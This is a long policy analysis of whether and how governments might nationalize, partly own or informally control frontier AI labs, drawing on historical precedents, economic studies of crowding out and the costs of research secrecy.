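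In June 2026 investors were talking about trillion-dollar valuations for OpenAI and Anthropic. Buying both at that price would cost the government about $2 trillion, or sixteen years of spending at the Manhattan Project rate. If the labs collapsed, it might pay a small fraction of that. Shareholders of an insolvent company usually receive nothing in bankruptcy, so refusing to compensate them would raise fewer constitutional problems than it would today.

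But the government would also get less, because researchers with other offers would leave within weeks, cloud providers own many of the chips, and the models would soon be out of date. Richer companies such as Microsoft or Google might outbid it for whatever was left. A government that wanted this option in the 2030s would need the legal power, some money and a pay scheme before the lab failed. Pay may be the easiest of these to solve, because contractors run most US national laboratories and do not have to follow civil service pay scales. A rescued lab run the same way could pay more than Schneier and Sanders would like.

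They also reject AGI as a fanciful and antisocial goal and want the public labs to make AI useful instead. A rescue on their terms could keep a skilled team together through a long slump but end the work that a national AGI project needs. The next government could make AGI the goal again, since it would own the lab.

If governments delay AGI by capping AI capabilities, the cap might make the labs unprofitable. Investors would then blame the state for their losses and demand compensation, and a government rescue of the labs would become more like an ordinary purchase.

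### Objections to public ownership

Huddleston and DeHaven argue that a government cannot fairly regulate companies it partly owns. Officials may hesitate to enforce a rule that lowers the value of the public's shares, and government buyers may favour the companies in the fund. Huddleston and DeHaven also doubt that anyone can tell this early which companies will last, and recall press articles that treated Yahoo and MySpace as unbeatable. This second problem gets worse the later transformative AI arrives, since today's leading labs may not be the ones that matter in 2045.

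A government could reduce its conflict of interest as both owner and regulator by buying small, non-voting stakes in every large lab and having managers who are independent of the regulators run them. Norway invests its oil money in roughly this way, although its managers do vote. A non-voting fund would give the government no control over AGI, and it would still favour established companies over new ones.

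Huddleston and DeHaven also cite the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who thinks taking half of a company's stock without payment is unconstitutional whatever Congress calls it. Sanders's supporters can answer that the Supreme Court has rarely treated a tax as a taking. In *Brushaber v. Union Pacific Railroad* (1916), however, the Court left room for an exception if a tax is so arbitrary that it amounts to confiscation. A 50 per cent levy on a few named or easily identified companies would be a strong test of that exception. Years of litigation could leave the labs' ownership uncertain through at least one change of president.

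The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* objects that a share in profits inevitably becomes a share in decisions. The free-market group also complains that AI companies are helping to design the arrangement, since OpenAI has published its own proposal for public wealth funds. General Motors is a mixed precedent. The Obama administration forced out the company's chief executive in 2009, before the government owned any shares, but afterwards it mostly left the managers alone and sold its stake as soon as it reasonably could. A government would probably be less hands-off with an AI lab if it thought the lab's technology was the future of military power.

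David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, warns that a central government AI could rewrite history, enforce political conformity and watch the whole population. He thinks government ownership would speed up a merger of corporate and state power that is already under way. But a government can put heavy pressure on a lab without owning it, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic in 2026, and Congress might find a public lab easier to supervise than a private one under informal pressure. Still, Anthropic was able to take the government to court because it was independent, which the managers of a state-owned lab could hardly do.

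Sacks worries that conservatives would be the victims of such a system. Both parties would probably control it at some point over eighteen years, so each has a reason to limit its powers before the other wins.

### Control without ownership

A government that can get most of what it wants from a private lab has little reason to buy it. A full takeover would remove the competition that helped put American labs ahead, be very expensive and lead to long court battles. Soft nationalization is more likely, with officials adding one measure at a time as their security concerns grow. They can place inspectors inside a lab, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power plants, or require approval for the largest training runs.

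The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that government control will start with reporting and testing, then extend to conditions on who may use a model, and then to secure facilities and direct government claims on computing power. Outright nationalization would follow only if those measures failed or a crisis struck. The article lists four events that could push Washington further along: a model with alarming abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the labs, and a Chinese breakthrough. Over eighteen years, military dependence looks the most likely, because it can build up through ordinary contracts without anyone deciding on it.

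The Pentagon and Anthropic disputed who sets the limits once that dependence exists. Anthropic supplied its Claude models for classified work but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Huddleston and DeHaven say the government then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", although it could have cancelled the contract and bought from someone else.

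On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government examine advanced models for 30 days before release. Companies may refuse, and the order rules out licensing. But the Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and regular consultation regardless of the order's terms.

Soon afterwards the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Claude Fable 5, the public version of its more powerful Mythos 5. Officials believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review could not establish who had the authority to decide, and suggests that cloud companies, intelligence agencies and White House staff improvised the process together.

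In late September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force that reports to the president and his chief of staff (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). The Hindustan Times reports that the force has 120 days to write a report on risks and standards, and that its charter raises the possibility of legally requiring labs to disclose security breaches. The Justice Department announced a separate task force on 5 November, which is based on a departmental memorandum, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence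 Task Force*.

Very little of this rests on a law that Congress passed for the purpose.

| Measure | Legal basis | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| "Supply-chain risk" label for Anthropic | Existing procurement law, as the Pentagon applied it | A Pentagon decision or a court ruling |
| Early access to new models | Executive order, with voluntary participation | A new order, or refusal by the companies |
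| Restriction of Claude Fable 5 | Unclear | A decision by the officials who imposed it |
| Federal shareholdings | Separate deals, without clear general authority | A sale |
| White House Accord | Voluntary promises | Withdrawal by the companies |
| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential decision | Presidential decision |
| Justice Department task force | Departmental memorandum | A new memorandum |

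Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the force lacks a lasting strategy authorized by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Trahan's point matters more for a long project than for the force's current work, because a president can ask officials for a report without a special law. But without such a law, the force has no powers of its own, and the next president could close it in January 2029 as easily as he or she could close the Genesis Mission.

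Congress may become more involved before then. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to investigate the companies' dealings with the administration. Those majorities could also write parts of the arrangement into law, though Trump could veto the legislation.

Informal control can outlast the officials who began it. If labs get used to showing each model to the government first, and the armed forces build their systems around those models, the practice may continue under a later president without an order. But neither side can rely much on an unwritten rule, because a lab cannot appeal against it and a government cannot enforce it.

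### American railways, 1917 to 1920

The United States has taken over a whole industry before and given it back. In December 1917, with freight trains stuck on the way to east coast ports, President Wilson took control of the railways under a 1916 law. Congress set the terms in a law passed in March 1918. The owners kept their property, and the government paid them a yearly rent equal to their average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The 1918 law required the government to return the railways within 21 months of the end of the war.

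The US government ran the railways as one system, with shared tracks and wagons, and raised wages and freight rates, but costs rose faster than income. After the armistice the official in charge asked for five more years of control, while the railway unions proposed permanent public ownership. Congress refused both, and the owners got their railways back on 1 March 1920. The 26 months of government control cost the Treasury more than $1 billion, over 1 per cent of a year's national output. Congress also guaranteed the companies' income for six months after the return and gave federal regulators more power over rates, which they kept for decades.

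The return was orderly because Congress had set the rent and the deadline near the start, and because the owners had never lost their title. A similar law could govern the temporary takeover of an AI lab, but the rent formula would fail because a company that has lost money for three years has no average income to replace.

### British steel, 1951 to 1988

In Britain the steel industry changed hands four times, mostly because the government did.

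| Date | Change | Cost or proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | A Labour government nationalizes about 80 companies | Roughly £240 million in government stock for the owners |
| From 1953 | The Conservatives sell them back | Sales take about ten years, and one large company never finds a buyer |
| 1967 | Labour nationalizes the 14 largest companies as the British Steel Corporation | Compensation for the owners, in some cases for companies the state had recently sold |
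| 1988 | The Conservatives sell the corporation | £2.5 billion for the Treasury, after the state had written off billions of pounds of debt |

The first period of state ownership was too short to change much inside the companies. Its main effect came afterwards, in the 1950s, when buyers demanded good terms to cover the risk that Labour would keep its promise to take the industry back. Fear of another seizure affects private investment as well as share prices.

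The second period lasted 21 years. British Steel lost about £1.8 billion in the financial year 1979–80, including the cost of closures. The corporation employed more than 250,000 people when it began and little more than 50,000 when the government sold it. Public ownership was not the only cause, since steelmakers across Europe and North America were also cutting jobs. Much of the recovery in productivity came in the 1980s, while the state still owned the company and was preparing it for private investors.

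The British steel industry changed ownership four times, at intervals averaging about twelve years. At that pace, an AGI project lasting from 2027 to 2045 would change ownership once or twice. But steel was an extreme case. The Conservatives left coal and the railways in public ownership after 1951, so a party that opposes nationalization does not always reverse it.

The UK Parliament passed a law in one day in April 2025 that let ministers direct how the Scunthorpe steelworks was run, while the Chinese company Jingye remained its owner.

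### What ownership does to a company

*From State to Market* (Megginson and Netter, 2001) reviewed research on privatization around the world and concluded that private companies are generally more efficient and more profitable than comparable state-owned ones. Much of that research concerns mature industries such as telecommunications, power and manufacturing. It also has a selection problem, since governments tend to sell the companies that buyers want.

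*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives a theory of when the state should do a job itself. A private contractor has stronger incentives both to innovate and to cut costs. Cutting costs is harmful when it lowers quality in ways the government cannot rule out by contract. State ownership is better when that harm would be serious and innovation does not matter much. The main example is prisons, where a contractor might save money by hiring less capable guards.

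AGI meets only part of that test. Nobody can yet specify exactly what makes a powerful AI system safe, which favours public ownership. But a project still looking for a way to build AGI depends on innovation, which favours private labs. This suggests leaving the search to companies and bringing in the state once dangerous systems are close. If governments are already holding back a known capability, innovation matters less and the argument for public ownership is stronger from the start.

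### China

The Chinese government has so many ways to influence the country's AI labs that it seldom needs to own them. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". Officials can review a company's security, require it to register its models, control its access to computing power and give it instructions through the Communist Party. State-owned companies build large computing centres and buy AI services, which draws private labs into national plans without changing who owns them.

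China also has reasons to leave the labs private. The labs depend on young engineers, open research and customers, and could lose all three in a takeover. A 2025 law reaffirmed the role of private companies in the economy. An article in the Cairo Review predicts formal nationalization only in exceptional cases, such as a war over Taiwan, a lab that becomes indispensable and resists guidance, or an American breakthrough that leaves China dependent on companies whose interests differ from the state's. Even then, Beijing would probably try tighter licensing and direct orders first. The article finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, while Anthropic has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency.

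Chinese planning runs in five-year periods that elections do not interrupt, and only four of them, including the present one, cover 2026 to 2045. A lab in Beijing does not face the risk that an opposition party will win the next election and sell it or break it up. The Cairo Review identifies a different danger, gradual overcontrol, in which each new duty takes a little more freedom from the researchers.

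Chinese policy can still change abruptly. In November 2020 regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin, and a long campaign against large technology companies followed. By 2023 officials were courting the industry again. Companies could not use an election calendar to predict either change. Xi Jinping would be 91 in January 2045, so a Chinese project running until then would probably have to survive at least one change of leader, with no fixed date or settled procedure for it.

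## What a state project does to private research

A national project can weaken private labs without owning them. Economists say that public research spending "crowds out" private research when it displaces it, and "crowds in" private research when it attracts more. A state AGI project could crowd out private work through competition for researchers, priority claims on chips and power, legal bans on rival training runs, and investors' fear of seizure. Shortages of people and chips tend to ease over eighteen years, but bans and the fear of seizure do more harm the longer they last.

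### Competition for researchers

Romer (2001) points out in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* that if people are the main input to research, spending on it equals the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay. When the number of researchers can't rise, extra money only raises their pay.

Suppose that only 10,000 people can do frontier AI research and each costs $1 million a year, so private labs spend $10 billion. A government project then spends another $2.5 billion to hire from the same pool. Pay rises to $1.25 million, the project hires 2,000 people, and the labs keep 8,000. The labs still spend $10 billion, so their spending has not been crowded out, but the labs have lost a fifth of their researchers.

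Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used US survey data on scientists' pay and found that federal research money raised it significantly, above all in fields close to defence. Romer reports that federal research spending rose by 11 per cent relative to GDP during the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, which on Goolsbee's estimates raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 per cent. Mining and civil engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise, according to *rerouting the pork barrel*. Companies without federal contracts had to match the higher pay, so their research became more expensive. Goolsbee concludes that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

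A crash project in 2027 would probably raise pay by more than that, because far fewer people have trained a frontier model than have studied physics. Over eighteen years, though, higher pay can attract newcomers. Romer's own figures show that the supply can grow, although he doubted that American universities respond well to demand. US universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates in natural science and engineering in 1986 and 19,000 in 1995. The number going to foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000, while the number going to US citizens rose only from about 8,000 to 10,000.

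A US security clearance normally requires citizenship, so a secret project would have to recruit from specialists who are US citizens, the group that grew more slowly. Private labs could hire noncitizens too. Even after two decades, cleared specialists might remain scarce and expensive.

### Priority claims on chips and power

A DX rating would put the project's chip orders ahead of everyone else's, so private labs would get fewer chips and run fewer experiments. Suppose factories make 100 units of AI chips a year and the project takes 25. That leaves 75 for the labs until manufacturers raise output to 125, when the labs can get 100 again.

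New chip factories take several years to build, so in a three-year race almost every chip the government takes would otherwise have gone to a company. An eighteen-year project could eventually enlarge the supply for everyone. But manufacturers will expand only if they expect the orders to continue, and a project that depends on annual budgets can't guarantee that. Long purchase contracts would do less harm to private labs than repeated emergency orders for the same number of chips. The same is true of electricity, since a power station needs customers for decades.

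The Defense Production Act might allow a president to go further. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to a clause that lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities essential to defence. A government could use it to reserve so much computing power that no private lab could carry out a frontier training run. The effect would be almost the same as nationalization, although the companies would keep their owners. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that lawyers dispute whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. The powers also need regular renewal, so a ban that relied on them could lapse before 2045.

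### The reactor monopoly, 1946 to 1954

Congress once gave the government a legal monopoly over a new technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all nuclear fuel and of every reactor except small research ones. Companies could work on reactors only as contractors. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state, and Westinghouse developed the reactor for the first nuclear submarine, but neither could build a nuclear power station and sell the electricity.

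In 1951 the Commission began to let teams of electricity and chemical companies study its reactor work, and industry pressed for a change in the law. In August 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own and run reactors under licence, although the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964.

Some companies moved quickly. In 1955 Commonwealth Edison in Chicago and Consolidated Edison in New York proposed building large reactors mainly with private money. General Electric's small Vallecitos plant in California began supplying the grid in 1957. Others wanted help, and the Commission offered research support and free use of fuel. Insurers would not cover the full cost of a serious accident, so in 1957 Congress limited the companies' liability and promised public money for damage beyond what private insurance covered. In December 1963 a New Jersey utility became the first to order a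 large reactor because it expected the electricity to be cheaper than electricity from coal. In 1966 and 1967 American utilities ordered about 50 more.

After the monopoly ended, it took more than nine years, several subsidies and a good deal of work by the manufacturers before reactors seemed to make commercial sense. Most American power reactors also descend from designs that the government had paid for, including the submarine reactor. Companies therefore got much of the technology they later sold from the programme that had excluded private owners.

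It is hard to know how long the monopoly delayed private nuclear power. Coal was cheap and reactor designs were immature, so private companies might not have built many power stations before 1954 anyway. A ban on private frontier training would do more damage because it would hit an industry that already has customers. The labs could keep selling their existing models, but those models lose most of their value within months. After eight years of a ban, the experienced staff would be working for the government, in other countries or on something else.

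### Fear of seizure

Investors may cut their spending before the state takes anything. A company that earns the same profit every year is worth profit/*r*, where *r* is the yearly return that investors demand. If *r* is 10 per cent, a profit of $10 million a year is worth $100 million. Now suppose that each year there is also a chance *h* that the state seizes the company and pays nothing. To make up for that risk, the yearly profit has to cover both the normal return and the expected loss, so the value falls to

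profit/(*r* + *h*)

With *h* at 5 per cent, the company is worth $10 million ÷ 0.15, or about $67 million, which is a third less. A research plan expected to earn 12 per cent would be worth funding without the risk of seizure, but not with it.

For a lab that hopes to profit mainly from AGI, the risk of nationalization reduces expected profit more the further away that profit is. If the owners have a chance *h* of losing the lab each year, their chance of still holding it after *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

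| Yearly risk of seizure without payment | Fall in value of a steady profit | Fall in value of a profit 3 years away | Fall in value of a profit 18 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 3% | 17% |
| 2% | 17% | 6% | 30% |
| 5% | 33% | 14% | 60% |
| 10% | 50% | 27% | 85% |

A late arrival therefore turns a modest deterrent into a serious one. A government is more likely to seize a lab that is close to AGI than one that sells customer-service software, so the threat would also shift investment, and with it labs' work, towards such software.

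Compensation can reduce or remove this effect. If the state promises to pay a share *c* of the company's market value, the formula becomes profit/(*r* + *h*(1 − *c*)). When *c* is one half, the company in the example is worth $80 million. When *c* is one, it is worth $100 million again, however likely a takeover is.

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, so if the government seized an American lab outright, the owners should be paid close to what it is worth. The amendment protects them less well against other measures. Courts seldom award compensation for rules that only reduce a company's value, so a ban on large training runs might cost shareholders a great deal without the government owing them anything. And if the government bought a lab during a slump, the market price might not reflect an AGI breakthrough that only the staff knew about.

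For now the risk of seizure is probably small. The forecasting workshop on US government projects gave a 4 per cent chance that a company nationalized during development would build the first system it asked about. If each leading lab faced a 4 per cent chance of uncompensated seizure over ten years, *h* would be about 0.4 per cent and a steady profit would lose about 4 per cent of its value. A president who openly threatened the labs could suddenly raise the risk of seizure.

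### When public money draws in private research

Despite these losses, public research money often helps private research. A government contract can teach a company's staff new methods, pay for equipment that they also use on other work, and show that there will be a customer for the product. But the company may use the money for work it would have done anyway. Its competitors may also give up on a field if they expect the contractor to reach the market first with taxpayer-funded technology.

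*Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviews 33 statistical results from about 35 years of research. In a third of them, public money on balance replaced private money.

| Data | Results reviewed | Results showing net replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, or units within them | 19 | 9 |
| Whole industries or economies | 14 | 2 |
| United States only | 21 | 9 |
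| Other data | 12 | 2 |

The first two rows cover all 33 results, and the last two divide the same results by country. Studies of whole industries may find more crowding in because they count benefits to companies that received no contract, but they also tend to count higher pay as extra research, which inflates their results. David and colleagues draw no general conclusion from the counts because the studies differ so much in quality and subject. One study estimated that each public dollar reduced private research by a dollar, while another estimated that it added a dollar.

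The review includes a survey of 25 companies doing energy research, which found that an extra dollar of federal money led them to spend six cents more of their own over two years. When the government withdrew a dollar, they cut their own spending by 25 cents over two years and by another 19 cents in the third. The survey was small and covered only one field, but if AI companies responded the same way, federal money that one Congress added and the next withdrew would leave private research spending lower than if Congress had never offered it.

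*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. Simple comparisons can mislead because governments may support industries that would have grown anyway, so the study uses changes in defence research budgets. These changes follow wars, elections and terrorist attacks more than the prospects of particular industries, and they affect aerospace far more than textiles. The data cover 26 industries in rich countries over 23 years, and thousands of French companies between 1980 and 2015.

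One study found that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 per cent, companies there spent 5 to 6 per cent more of their own money on research. The comparable estimate for French industry was lower, at about 3.5 per cent. In American aerospace in 2002, about $3.0 billion of defence research led to about $1.9 billion of private research. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries, so an American project might stimulate research by its rivals too.

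### Lessons from the Second World War and Apollo

During the Second World War, the United States bought much of its science from outside the government. *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) describes how the Office of Scientific Research and Development signed thousands of contracts with companies and universities, and compares the counties and technologies that received most of this money with those that received less. According to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, patenting in the best-funded counties surged during the war, fell back to its earlier level, and then began a long rise. Most of that growth came in counties that were already strong in the same technologies. Gross and Sampat found that the effects on local industry and employment lasted until at least the 1970s.

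The wartime office closed soon after the war, and its contractors kept the people and skills they had gained. An AGI project lasting until 2045 might keep its staff for most of their careers, so private companies would wait much longer for the same benefit.

The economic record of the space race is less impressive. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) conclude that the moon programme had "only modest" economic effects. They used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify what a space programme needed. They then compared growth between 1947 and 1992 in industries and counties that had patented similar technology before 1958 with growth in others. NASA's contracts raised manufacturing output, employment and investment in space-related industries. In an earlier draft, Kantor and Whalley estimated that each dollar of contracts added about $1.60 to local manufacturing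 output, roughly as much as other government spending would have added. They detected no productivity gains among neighbouring companies.

Kantor and Whalley measured factory output, not private research budgets, so their evidence about crowding out is only indirect. They also acknowledge that they may have missed benefits from universities and NASA's own centres, and benefits outside manufacturing. Still, their findings are a reason not to justify an AGI project by its expected spin-offs.

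Broader public research has a better record. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied changes in the budgets of five major federal agencies since the Second World War and estimated returns of 140 to 210 per cent on non-defence research. Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, explains that when the government's accumulated investment in research grows by 1 per cent, national productivity tends to be about 0.2 per cent higher 8 to 15 years later. A three-year project would end before such gains appeared, while an eighteen-year project could benefit from its own early research.

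### Buying from companies or replacing them

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different outcomes. Goolsbee measured pay, Moretti and colleagues measured companies' research spending, Gross and Sampat mainly measured patents, and Kantor and Whalley measured manufacturing. A defence programme can raise engineers' pay within a year or two and lead contractors to do more research, yet have no visible effect on nearby factories. The programmes also had different goals. Wartime research covered many fields with later civilian uses, while NASA needed particular machines to reach the Moon.

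The more important point for an AGI project is that almost all of this evidence for crowding in comes from governments that bought research from companies. In the main comparison by Moretti and colleagues, the government paid private companies to do research. When the comparison included public research money for universities and government laboratories, there was no significant effect on what companies spent. The wartime programme also worked through contracts, and contractors made up about 90 per cent of NASA's workforce in 1965.

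A project that moved researchers to a government site and kept its models there would lose most of those benefits. Companies would not gain the skills or equipment, and could not expect to sell the government a product that it made for itself. They would still have to pay more for the remaining researchers. Goolsbee's result therefore applies to such a project much better than the 5 to 6 per cent gain does.

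The forecasting workshop considered a consortium of labs the most likely form of state project. A consortium would resemble NASA's contracts if members were allowed to use what they learned in their own products, and would be closer to the reactor monopoly if they were not. Labs left out could suffer under either arrangement, because their competitors would have had years of public support.

David and colleagues also describe a model in which crowding in is more likely when the government's share of all research is small, higher pay quickly attracts more researchers, returns to private research fall only slowly as companies do more of it, and the money comes as grants, which carry no promise to buy a product. A crash project to build AGI would miss at least two of these conditions, because it would use contracts and hire from a small group of specialists. A modest grant programme in the 2030s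 would meet them much better.

### Small losses over eighteen years

A small reduction in the rate of progress matters much more in a long project than in a short one. Suppose private labs get 30 per cent more from each research dollar every year, and a state project reduces that gain to 25 per cent. After three years they are 11 per cent behind where they would have been, since (1.25 ÷ 1.30)³ is 0.89. After eighteen years, in 2045, they are 51 per cent behind and need about three more years to catch up to where they would have been.

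The five-point loss is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true figure. The example also assumes that the loss continues every year. If launching the project sets the labs back one year and has no further effect, they are one year behind in both 2030 and 2045. Bans and fear of seizure are more likely than a single round of hiring to cause a continuing loss.

Gains compound in the same way. If public research raised the yearly improvement from 30 to 31 per cent, after eighteen years the labs would be about 15 per cent ahead of where they would otherwise have been. The country as a whole might also lose nothing if the project did as much useful research as the labs gave up and shared it with them, though a secret project would share very little.

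If governments are deliberately delaying AGI, slower private progress is part of the purpose. The harm is then the loss of useful work that the restrictions stop unintentionally, such as medical research that needs a large model but poses little danger.

### Competition, duplication and safety

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, rejects central control of AI in every form, including public shareholdings. It sees markets as a way to discover which ideas work, through many attempts and failures. Under state control, officials would decide which companies, methods and uses deserve support. R Street points out that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. It prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

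Its main historical example is the internet, where entrepreneurs could experiment without permission. But the internet grew out of defence research, so it is better evidence for public research followed by open competition than for keeping the government out.

The case for a single project is that competition wastes effort and rewards haste. Several labs may each spend billions to train nearly the same model. Suppose the first lab to offer a new ability gains $10 billion in sales, and a rival would have offered it a month later. The public gets the ability only a month sooner, but each lab has a reason to spend up to $10 billion to be first and to skip a month of safety tests. Competition also discourages safety research, because a lab that publishes a good safety method pays for the work while its competitors share the benefit.

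Whether duplication is wasteful depends on how different the labs' methods are. If five labs try independent methods and each has a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. If all five use the same method, and it works for all or none, the chance is still 20 per cent. Today's frontier models are very similar, which weakens R Street's argument. But if AGI is delayed until the 2040s because current methods fall short, small labs with unusual ideas become more valuable, and those are the labs a central project is most likely to overlook.

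A state project can try different approaches by running several teams. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each approach to safety, because nobody yet knows which will work. But the teams would still depend on one budget and one leadership, so a single mistaken decision could close them all, whereas independent companies decide separately and can make different mistakes.

Central control has a clearer advantage in stopping dangerous work. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving a government project a board with legal power to block new training runs, and a way for technical staff to trigger an emergency pause. A single project can stop on its own authority, whereas a lab that stops alone may just lose customers. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralize AI development, and warns that a careless project could harm national security more than the present system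 does. A government under pressure to beat China might also ignore the board.

Some of these benefits do not require a monopoly. The government could pay companies and universities for safety research they neglect, and apply the same testing rules to every lab. These measures would no longer be enough once several labs could build a system that should not be built in a hurry.

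## What decades of secrecy do to the research

A national project on a secure site would separate its researchers from most of the world's scientists. The reason to accept that loss is to prevent theft, since anyone who copies a model's weights gets the result of all the spending behind them. Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that a theft would be worst just after a lab had trained a model able to do AI research by itself. China could run copies of the model to improve its own systems, and any American lead would disappear. Harris and Harris add that the thief might even take the lead, because it would have its own discoveries as well as the stolen ones.

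Methods are harder to guard than weights because people carry them in their heads. Lab researchers told Harris and Harris that one insight can make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert can explain it to another in ten minutes. Aschenbrenner still thinks such secrets can be kept, because perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need the details of a given breakthrough, and some trading firms successfully protect ideas that are just as easy to pass on.

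His historical example is graphite. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. A few months later the German physicist Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite would not work. The Germans had no American figure to check against and chose heavy water, which was scarce. Some historians doubt that this was decisive, because other German scientists suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement and the army still thought heavy water more practical. Either way, the secret was a single result that had to be kept for only a few years.

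Protecting secrets from a determined state would disrupt research much more than leaving one paper unpublished. Aschenbrenner wants data centres cut off from outside networks, research in rooms built to defeat eavesdropping, constant monitoring of staff, and limits on their freedom to leave. He answers the objection that this would slow research by arguing that a country working at 90 per cent of full speed with its secrets intact is better off than one at full speed whose rivals get everything. At 90 per cent speed, three years of work takes four months longer, and eighteen years of work takes two years longer. A two-year delay may still be worth accepting if theft would otherwise keep China level throughout, but it isn't if China would discover most of the secrets for itself.

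### Why classification outlasts its reason

Officials who are unsure whether to release a document tend to withhold it. They can lose their careers or go to prison for releasing one that helps an enemy, but they seldom suffer for keeping a harmless one secret, because the people who could have used it don't know it exists.

Secrecy also spreads from old work to new. Anyone who uses classified material in a new document has to carry over its classification marking. If a 2035 paper on AI safety relies on a secret result from 2028, at least part of the paper becomes secret too, as do later papers that draw on that part. The rules don't require anyone to check whether the 2028 result still matters.

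Declassification review cannot keep up with the volume of classified material. Issues in Science and Technology's *Summer 1997 Update* (1997) put the US government's backlog at more than 1.5 billion pages, while officials were still making about 3 million new classification decisions a year, a record low. A reviewer who read 1,000 pages a day, 250 days a year, would need more than 6,000 years to clear the backlog alone. AI could speed up the reading, but a person would probably still have to take responsibility for each release.

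Congress went further for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making or using them is automatically secret from the moment anyone creates it until the government decides to release it. The rule can apply to people who never worked for the government. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its writer had put together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. A comparable law for AGI could make a graduate student's idea secret before the student had told anyone about it.

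Congress created a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan to examine the whole secrecy system. Its 1997 report, *Protecting Secrets and Reducing Secrecy*, describes serious doubts about how well the system protects secrets and how well it releases information. The Commission thought the two aims support each other, since officials can guard a few real secrets better than a large number of doubtful ones. *Moynihan commission calls overhaul secrecy system*, from the American press freedom group RCFP, lists the Commission's main proposals. Information would stay secret for only ten years unless an agency renewed the case for it, and beyond thirty years only if the agency showed that release would do harm.

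Members of the Commission introduced a bill with support from both parties, but Congress never passed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy*. Almost twenty years later, Tom Blanton, who directs a private archive of declassified documents, told Congress that most of the recommendations had never been carried out (Blanton, 2016, in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today*). One exception was a national declassification centre, which President Obama set up in 2009. An emergency can create a system of secrecy much faster than later governments can reform it. In a book reviewed in *The Perils of Keeping Secrets* (Issues in Science and Technology), Moynihan traced much of the American system to eleven weeks in the spring of 1917, when Congress debated and passed the Espionage Act.

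### Secret patents in the Second World War

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) provides the best evidence on how secrecy affects private invention, which the Moynihan Commission did not study. The paper examines how the US Patent Office suppressed inventions during the Second World War. From July 1940, the office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret and could delay the patent. It issued about 11,200 of these orders, covering roughly one application in 25. The share was a quarter to a third among computing and communications inventions, which included radar.

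Four government bodies reviewed the patent applications. A recommendation from any one of them was enough to impose secrecy, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office lifted it. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave an order in place. Few orders ended early. After the war, the Patent Office cancelled nearly all the orders at once on 30 November 1945.

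Because the orders ended together, an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for years and one from early 1945 for only months. Gross compared secret patents with ordinary ones from the same field and year, then checked whether the gap was wider for those that had been secret longest. A simple comparison would have made secrecy look harmless or even helpful, because reviewers had picked out unusually important inventions. He left out the atomic bomb patents, which stayed secret after the war.

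The effects depended on whether a company worked for the government.

- Among inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. Most of the missing citations would have come from inventions made three or four years afterwards, and the gap then faded.
- Gross found no such effect for contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers.
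- Companies that had received many orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting in it, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small companies and those without contracts reacted most.

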